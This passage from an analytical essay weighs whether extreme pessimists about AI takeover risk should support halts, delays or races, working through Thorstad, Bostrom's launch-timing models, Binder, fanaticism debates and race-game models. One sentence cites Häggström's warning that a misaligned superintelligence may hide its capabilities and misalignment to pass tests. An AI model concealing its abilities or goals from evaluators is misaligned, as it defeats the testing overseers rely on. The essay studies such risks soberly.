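Doubt can also change whether a large policy is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a halt that halves the chance of control if it fails, attempting the halt was worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of control but a mistake at 2%. Doubt of only 5% raises the pessimist's estimate from 0.1% to just over 2%, so the pessimist may have to worry about side effects almost as much as a moderate does. Real halts may have better odds or milder side effects than this one, but a pessimist who is 95% certain that control is hopeless still has to consider both.

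Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of inference, mainly because being wrong about a difficult project rarely makes it easier. If an engineer's theory of rocketry is mistaken, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner than to land on target with half the expected fuel. So the 5% should not all go to a hopeful model. If nine tenths of it goes to models on which survival is impossible, the overall chance drops to about 0.3%. Even then, two thirds of that chance comes from the remaining half a percent of hopeful credence, so most of it still lies in worlds where the pessimist is wrong.

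Yudkowsky appears to accept that part, since the post says that humanity's last hope is to be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes things easier. The disagreement is about whether anyone can predict what that mistake will be. Good surprises happen, but the particular surprise that would rescue somebody's favorite plan is much less likely than a good surprise of some kind. This favors preparations that would help with many of the possible surprises, such as training capable research teams and keeping public discussion honest. It is a weaker argument against a project like the second one above, as long as its supporters have estimated its chance of success honestly and checked that it does little harm if the pessimistic model is right.

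### Whether high risk makes survival less valuable

The discussion so far has assumed that a percentage point of survival has a fixed value. But surviving this century is worth less if humanity then faces the same danger in the next one. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues on this basis that pessimism about human extinction weakens the usual case for trying to prevent it. Many philosophers hold that even a small reduction in the risk would have astronomical value, because humanity could go on to flourish for billions of years. Thorstad replies that a pessimist has little reason to expect such a long future.

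The argument starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and in every century humanity faces the same risk r of extinction. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on, which gives the future an expected value of

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries. If r is 20%, it is worth only four.

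Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which simplifies to f × v and doesn't depend on the risk. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%. If people instead remove one percentage point of risk, the gain is smaller for the pessimist. It is a twentieth of a century when r is 20% and half a century when r is 2%.

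Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most add little to the value a pessimist would place on reducing risk. If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but the increase is far larger for optimists about risk than for pessimists. When the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century if the risk per century is 20%, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on would be worth only five ninths of the present century.

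Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) covers Thorstad's argument about how much good it would do to reduce the risk. The headline is easy to misread as a claim that feeling optimistic makes extinction less likely, which it doesn't.

The argument also leaves the earlier calculation largely intact. Suppose a pessimist puts r at 99.9% for every century, and a project doubles the chance of surviving this one from 0.1% to 0.2%. On Thorstad's model, the gain is about a thousandth of a century of human life. If a century contains 10 billion lives, that is 10 million lives, close to the 8 million calculated above. The pessimist can no longer count the billions of future years but can still count the people alive now. Thorstad likewise concludes that preventing extinction may be valuable without being astronomically valuable.

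The most promising reply is that the danger may be temporary. Humanity could be in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. With a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only until the end of the weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other faces a whole year of danger, will almost certainly die, and might prefer to enjoy the time left.

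Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists usually attribute the risk to powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful. They hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail in their accounts of how that would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model provides a better argument that the risk will fall. In the model, societies spend more of their wealth on safety as they grow richer and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the dangers that pessimists fear most, including AI, come from technological progress.

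Thorstad mentions in a footnote, but leaves aside, the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. If people built a superintelligence that they controlled, it might protect them from later dangers. Suppose the risk is 99% this century but only 0.1% in every later century. Getting through this century is then worth a thousand centuries, and raising the chance of doing so from 1% to 2% is worth ten centuries. If the risk stayed at 99% forever, the same improvement would be worth about a hundredth of a century.

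Yampolskiy's view offers less hope of safety later. If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, humanity can survive this century only by not building one, and people could still build one in the next. If the chance of that is 20% in each later century, surviving this one is worth five more centuries on average, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

Another possible argument is that nobody should be very confident about the distant future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Similarly, Tarsney suggests that the time of perils seems too plausible to deserve less than a 0.1% chance. Suppose a pessimist gives a 0.1% chance to the idea that, after this century, the risk falls to one in a million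 per century. This adds about a thousand centuries to the expected value of getting through the present one. The stakes are then astronomical again, but only because of a small chance of an enormously valuable future, and philosophers disagree about how much weight such chances deserve.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would be comfortable choosing it, but less so as the chance shrinks. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and spending it on speculative physics research. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of making it possible, in the far future,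 to create infinitely many blissful lives. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on the value of additional lives must fund the research.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. Monton's reason is that people who always maximize expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor or close to death without gaining anything.

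Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a comfortable position on small chances of huge payoffs. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers a slightly lower chance of a hundred years. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces your chance of getting them by a thousandth of its current level, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living for an unimaginably long time, and you die that night.

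To avoid this ending, you must either refuse one of the exchanges, even though a tiny increase in risk could make the prize as large as you like, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call it timid to refuse and reckless to accept every exchange. They find all three positions hard to believe.

Beckstead and Thomas also found technical faults in the rule of ignoring small probabilities. Every outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. A person offered a 50% chance of ten happy years could divide that outcome into countless slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold, and so ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, which they still use to break ties, but they argue that even this version is implausibly timid.

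Wilkinson accepts the strange verdict about the physics because the alternatives seem worse. People who reject it may, for instance, have to let their choice between charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. If the world's total value has an upper limit, then the better the ancient Egyptians' lives were, the closer we already are to that limit and the less any new benefit can add. Tarsney takes a middle position: a rational person may give tiny probabilities a lot of weight or rather little, but may not go to either extreme.

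Most near-zero estimates of the odds of surviving AI are far too large for this dispute to matter. A 0.1% chance is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends a version of Monton's rule, applies it to probabilities on the order of one in 10^20 and accepts that people sensibly wear helmets and seat belts against one-in-a-million dangers. Yampolskiy's most extreme estimate leaves a one in a hundred million chance of survival, which is small enough that the dispute could matter. But if someone with that estimate gives a one-in-a-million chance to a model that puts survival at 40%, they should raise their estimate to about 40 in a hundred million. To reach one in 10^20, a pessimist would have to be almost certain that all such models are wrong.

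An individual's contribution is a harder case. If 10,000 researchers together raise the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, each adds about one in a million on average. If each of them ignored a difference that small, none would do the work, and the chance would stay at 1%. The most natural reading of Monton's rule avoids this result, because it sets an outcome's probability to zero only when that probability falls below a threshold. Survival at 1% or 2% is well above any reasonable threshold, so a small change in it still counts. But a pessimist who applies the rule to the chance of personally making the difference may find that chance small enough to ignore.

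The dispute matters most when a small probability is multiplied by an astronomically large future. A 0.1-point improvement is worth millions of lives even if we count only people alive now, so a pessimist can justify a serious effort without appealing to billions of years of civilization. Someone who relies on those billions of years to justify a one-in-10^15 improvement does have to take a side. But even people who ignore tiny probabilities may have reason to care about the far future, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

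Tarsney reaches a similar result with a different argument. We are deeply uncertain about how much good and bad there is in the rest of the universe. When this uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value also gives the better chance of reaching any given total of value, so even cautious people should choose it. Tarsney thinks this argument probably covers donations to prevent extinction, but it fails when the probabilities become small enough. For example, there is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new germ that could wipe out humanity but doesn't make you ill. A person who gave every tiny chance its full weight might have to wear full protective equipment to work for life, and Tarsney thinks a rational person may decline to do so.

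## Whether mortality makes a bad gamble on superintelligence worth taking

Without superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century. A superintelligence under human control might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging, so even a pessimist may have a reason to want one soon. A 5% chance of living another thousand years is worth fifty years in expectation, which is more than most people have left.

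Bostrom works out this argument in detail from a person-affecting view. He considers how long people live and how good their lives are, and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### The surgery analogy and the 97% threshold

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months, although the risk on any given day is small. The surgery could kill them immediately or give them many healthy years. Forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

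In the simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence now or never do. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a life would last about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the chance of failure, launching gives people more years in expectation if

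(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Launching gives the average person more expected years of life than not launching whenever the risk x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 95% risk, launching gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without it. At a 99% risk, it gives only 14.

The highest acceptable risk depends on how much longer people would live after a successful launch. If a launch added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. If people lived for a million years, it would be 99.996%. Bostrom concedes that his figure of 1,400 years is somewhat arbitrary and mainly illustrative. The threshold also depends on how many people get the medicine. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper worried that only billionaires would. If one person in ten got it and the rest lived as long as they do now, the threshold would fall to 77%, and if one in a hundred did,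 it would fall to 25%.

### When to launch

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Bostrom's timing model adds this option, with four quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
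- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g of its current level every year, r = −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small.

After t years the risk is p0·e^(−r·t), and a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes success more likely but gives people more time to die first. The two effects balance when the slope of E(t) is zero, which happens when the risk has fallen to

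(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Solving for the date gives the best launch time,

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that people should launch at once. If r is zero, the formula doesn't apply, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching. Here are the results for two levels of extreme pessimism.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait if risk is 95% now | Best wait if risk is 99% now | Expected years with best timing, from 95% |
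|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | Forever | 70 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 17 years | 58 years | 74 |
| 1% | 69% | 31 years | 36 years | 218 |
| 2% | 54% | 28 years | 30 years | 340 |
| 10% | 19% | 15 years | 16 years | 787 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 years | 5 years | 1,204 |

These figures match Bostrom's published ones except in one cell. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper's table gives 14.3 years. A commenter who recoded the model identified this as a typo for 31.4.

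In the top row, the answer changes from "now" to "never" between a risk of 95% and one of 99%, so two extreme pessimists, one at each figure, should make opposite choices. In the lower rows, that difference hardly matters. If research cuts the risk by 2% a year, the best wait is 28 years if the risk starts at 95%, 30 years if it starts at 99% and 31 years if it starts at 99.9%. So an extreme pessimist mostly needs to know whether waiting improves the odds. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect a long delay to help, they should want to wait for decades even on this model. Yampolskiy expects little from delay and puts the risk above 97%, so he should never want a launch.

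How much people would gain from a successful launch also matters much less once waiting reduces the risk. With no safety progress, a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. At Yampolskiy's most extreme estimate of the risk, a successful launch would have to give each person more than four billion years of life to justify the gamble. But if the risk falls by 2% a year, even an infinitely long life would raise the risk at which to launch only from 54% to 55%, because people who want that life badly also want the launch to succeed.

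However, a steady percentage fall in risk is a generous assumption for a pessimist. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 2% of its level in the first year, the chance of success triples, from 1% to about 3%. If research instead doubles the odds of success every ten years, a pessimist who starts at 99% risk should wait about 76 years. Few people alive today would live to see the launch, but averaged over all of them, life expectancy would be 173 years, compared with 14 with an immediate launch.

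### People who can afford to wait

The model also assumes that people die at the same rate at every age. A 2.5% annual death rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The real number is around 60 million, or about 0.75%. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come near the end of that period, so a short delay is less harmful than it looks in the model.

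The difference overturns the advice to launch now at a 95% risk. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting a year still gives the average person almost one more year of ordinary life. But 0.75% of people die before they can take a gamble worth 70 years, a loss of about half a year per person, so waiting is better. At the real death rate and with no safety progress, launching immediately beats waiting a year only if the risk is below about 90%. Between 90% and 97%, the gamble is worth taking eventually, but most people have no reason to take it yet.

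Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people could postpone superintelligence endlessly if they decide again every year, because older people die and the younger ones who replace them also have decades to lose. The basic model avoids this problem if safety is improving, because its rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of research brings that level closer. A commenter had objected that if the model recommended waiting three years, it would recommend the same wait again three years later.

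How much risk is worth taking also depends on age. Somebody with 8 years left does better by launching now than never at any risk below 99.4%, while for a child with 70 years left the limit is 95%. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer, arguing that people may value extra years less in old age only because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness. Many old people seem to value extra time even when they are ill. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

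### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today, so most of a 1,400-year life counts for almost nothing. Bostrom also considers the case where life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes the gamble more attractive.

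Bostrom also adjusts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He therefore raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from research on health. A life with twice as many such years is then only about 1.67 times as good, and it would have to be at least twice as good to justify the coin toss.

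If waiting doesn't help, Bostrom's formulas give these limits for launching now instead of never:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, and life afterwards is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% |

Bostrom writes that such adjustments shift the recommendations without overturning the basic result. That seems fair for somebody who thinks the risk is 20%. For an extreme pessimist who puts it at 95%, any of the adjustments in the lower three rows changes the recommendation from "launch now" to "never". Assuming a longer life after a successful launch doesn't change this, because with a 3% discount rate even an endless life would raise the risk limit only from 44% to 45%.

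The adjustments make less difference if waiting does reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 15 years in the basic model, 17 with discounting alone and 14 with all three adjustments. But if the risk falls by only 2% a year, discounting alone extends the best wait from 28 years to 53.

The economist Charles Jones studies a related trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. A yearly risk of 1%, for example, adds up to about 33% over forty years. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

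A simplified example with a single gamble shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth five times that income. AI will either kill everyone or make everyone permanently richer without lengthening their lives. The highest acceptable risk is then:

| Value of extra income | People become 10 times richer | People become 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar is worth the same | 64% | 95% |
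| Every doubling of income is worth the same | 32% | 48% |
| The benefit levels off faster (value 6 − 1/income, with today's income as 1) | 15% | 17% |

In the last row, people already have most of what money can give them, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 17%. Longer lives would give them more time to enjoy what they have. If AI also doubled their remaining lifespan, the limit in the bottom right cell would rise from 17% to 58%. Jones likewise finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. An extreme pessimist would therefore have to justify a launch mainly by longer lives, since greater wealth is unlikely to be enough.

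### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so Bostrom also considers a model with two phases. In the first, researchers can only study weaker systems, and in the second, they have the superintelligent system and can test it before deploying it widely. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest just after they get it. In the paper's scenarios, the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. It has fallen by nearly half after about sixteen months.

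If the system existed now, the best pause would be 6.3 years, whether the initial risk was 95% or 99%. With the slower rate of progress in the middle period, launching after that pause would still carry a risk of around 40%. If the system were ten years away and safety research made steady progress in the meantime, the best pause once it arrived would be only 1.3 years.

Bostrom then lets people choose how quickly to reach the second phase. With 5% progress a year beforehand, the best launch date is about 10 years from now if the current risk is 95%, and a little under 11 years if it is 99%. If the system would otherwise arrive in five years, people should therefore delay it by five or six years, and if it would take twenty, they should launch it nine or ten years sooner. Under this model, even someone who puts the risk at 99% should accelerate, but only if they expect superintelligence to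 be a long way off.

This result relies on the burst of learning in the second phase, which many extreme pessimists would deny. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its intelligence and its misalignment. Such a system could pass its tests. Bostrom also models testing, and finds that it helps people launch sooner when the results are good and later when they are bad. But in that model, a system with a 95% risk fails each test 95% of the time. People also start out considering seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% equally likely, which makes the average risk 50%, so the testing model doesn't describe an extreme pessimist.

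Bostrom sums up the paper's advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and be ready to pause before deploying it. According to the paper, its models do not imply any particular policy. No one controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to delay it could backfire. In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile.

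### The deal that kills 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also represent the fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves about 240 million survivors who could have children.

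Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The certain deal also leaves some people dead and others with very long lives, and many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

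The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI. It does much less to justify a company's decision to launch a system it expects to kill everyone, since the launch is the company's own act. The commenter's comparison shows that adding up life-years leaves out something most people care about, a point Bostrom largely accepts. It doesn't show that every risky launch is wrong.

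### Consent and what people want

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and with superintelligence the patient is everyone on Earth. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree may be asking too much, since it would amount to a ban, but that a launch should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds the paper's failure to discuss consent shockingly elitist. He also doubts that the average person would risk being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, whether the risk of death was 95%, 20% or even 1%.

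Bostrom came closest to answering this objection when he replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that it can still be useful to analyze the trade-offs beforehand. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking the patient. Bostrom also expects that the people and institutions that decide will not be the most legitimate ones.

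Other critics said that, besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, many existing people want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because young people who have time to wait also love parents and grandparents who don't. That argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive, which he leaves for a separate analysis.

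The strength of that wish became one of the main disputes in the thread. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, and often leave future generations with large debts. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic said almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life.

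The critic seems right about that, and a moderate concern for the future makes the best wait much longer. The commenter who recoded Bostrom's model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years. If it starts at 95%, the same sacrifice extends the wait from 15 years to about 26 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

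### Corrections that matter more at high risk

At a 95% risk of catastrophe with no safety progress, launching superintelligence now gives the average person an expected 70 more years of life instead of 40. This 30-year gain is small compared with the 1,400 years a successful launch would bring, so small changes in the assumptions can erase it.

Some outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter feared that powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Others replied that masters would have no economic use for human servants once machines did everything better, though the commenter thought some people enjoy power for its own sake. If such an outcome lasted 1,400 years, and each year were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the advantage of launching at a 95% risk would disappear once these outcomes made up 2.1 percentage points of that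 risk. At a 50% risk, they would have to make up 47 points. However, Bostrom notes that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than his figures suggest, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If ordinary research had more than a 2.2% chance of giving people the same 1,400 years, a pessimist who puts the risk at 95% would do better never to launch. Bostrom includes a scenario in which the death rate drops sharply before the launch. With all three adjustments, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to about 25 if the system exists now and carries a 95% risk. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which a commenter called a strange omission in a paper that models safety progress so carefully.

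Bostrom answered that progress against aging has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility is another reason to start any pause as late as possible. Several readers suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He agreed that advances in either field would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

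### The same calculation for humanity as a whole

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks when to launch if the aim is for humanity to survive. The calculation resembles Bostrom's, but the danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. If δ is the yearly chance of that, people should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to

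δ/(δ + r).

In Binder's example, humanity's yearly chance of extinction, δ, is 0.1%, and the risk from launching AI falls by a tenth of its value each year, so the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 1%. With the same rate of progress, the best time in Bostrom's basic model is when the risk reaches 19%, because the model is based on an average individual, who is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct. If the risk starts at 99%, people should wait about 44 years if their priority is humanity's survival, but only about 16 years if it is their own.

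Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of even a few percent could be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more. Safety research can therefore backfire. If a new technique cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, the risk is still far too high for humanity in Binder's example, but low enough for somebody who follows Bostrom's basic model to launch.

If research can't reduce the risk at all, the best choice in Binder's model is to launch immediately, even if that risk is 99.9%. With a constant background danger, humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, and waiting makes that more likely to happen before anyone launches. This result depends on treating whatever happens before a successful launch as worthless compared with what comes after. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about a thousand years on average without superintelligence. If those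 years count, a launch with a 1% chance of success is worthwhile only if success would give humanity the equivalent of more than 100,000 years. Someone who hopes for a future of millions of years may accept that gamble, so concern for future generations doesn't always favor caution. But they would also have to believe that humanity has no other way to reduce the background danger.

### Accelerating for the sake of people now alive

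Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has also argued for acceleration for the sake of people now alive. A commenter on Bostrom's post similarly argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. The commenter thinks policy should usually serve people who are alive or soon will be, and shouldn't treat their interests as negligible because of speculation about the next million years.

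One reply was that a delayed cure is a missed benefit rather than a harm, though that distinction is unlikely to comfort a patient who dies waiting. A stronger reply was that fast development also endangers people now alive, who could lose their jobs or political power, or be killed. So even someone who accepts the commenter's moral view has to compare the lives lost to a delay with the lives it would save.

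At the real death rate of 0.75% a year, and with a prize of 1,400 years, a one-year delay benefits the average living person only if it cuts the risk by at least this much:

| Risk if people launch now | Smallest yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 95% | None |

Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 5% can reasonably argue that delay will hurt people now alive, because safety research would have to be very productive to make up for a year of deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, a year's delay is worthwhile even without any safety progress, because the extra year of ordinary life is worth more than the small chance of benefiting from superintelligence that people lose by dying before the launch.

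## Whether a pessimist has reason to win the race against rivals

Bostrom's patient can postpone the operation. But several companies and at least two governments might build a superintelligence, and none of them can postpone it for the others. Someone who would rather wait may therefore reason like this:

1. If we don't build superintelligence, somebody else will.
2. It is better for us to build it than for them to.
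3. So we should build it first.

An extreme pessimist should not accept step 2, because if an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, it makes no difference who built it. It is better for us to build it only if we are noticeably more likely than our rivals to keep control of it, and the usual version of the argument omits that premise.

### "Better us than them" in 2026

The AI company Anthropic gives a version of the argument in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company would rather have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than those who care less about it.

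Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies similar reasoning to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. He proposed that companies slow down together, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

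Amodei's main rivals agreed about slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company had been discussing it for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not agree. President Trump refused, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI (newsletter writer Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six companies and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

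Unlike most people who make the argument, Amodei states its missing premise, that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So he doesn't offer the argument to extreme pessimists, who believe that AI can't be built safely.

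### What winning is worth when control is unlikely

Suppose somebody is certain to build superintelligence soon. Let a be the chance of control if we build it first, and b the chance if our rival does. Winning the race raises the chance of control by a − b. That is a gain of 20 percentage points for a moderate who puts a at 60% and b at 40%, and 1 percentage point for a pessimist who puts them at 2% and 1%.

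One percentage point still amounts to 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. If the race were inevitable and racing had no other effects, even this pessimist should want to win it. The argument fails completely only if a and b are equal, as they must be if both are zero. Otherwise, the pessimist has to compare a small gain with whatever harm racing does.

The fear that a rival will use superintelligence to set up a dictatorship gives a pessimist less reason to race than it seems to. A government can use a superintelligence to dominate the world only if it can control it, so someone who thinks nobody can control one shouldn't worry much about a rival doing so. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a superintelligence we control is worth 100, and one the rival controls is worth −100. If we would have a 2% chance of controlling it after winning the race, and the rival would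 have a 1% chance, then winning is worth 2 and losing is worth −1, a difference of 3. That is three times the difference if we didn't mind who was in control, but still only 3% of the value of a superintelligence we control. A rival could also gain military power from AI that falls short of superintelligence, but that is a reason to keep up in those weaker systems, not to build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

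### Racing as a game between two states

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) presented the first formal model of such a race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, everyone gets zero. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The weaker team loses, but it can win by cutting its safety below 0.4, and the stronger team can respond by cutting its own. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's progress.

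Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this model to two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. The result depends on these quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
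- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubts about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that a winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

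The last figure means that a racing state which wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base it loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (chance of losing) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C],

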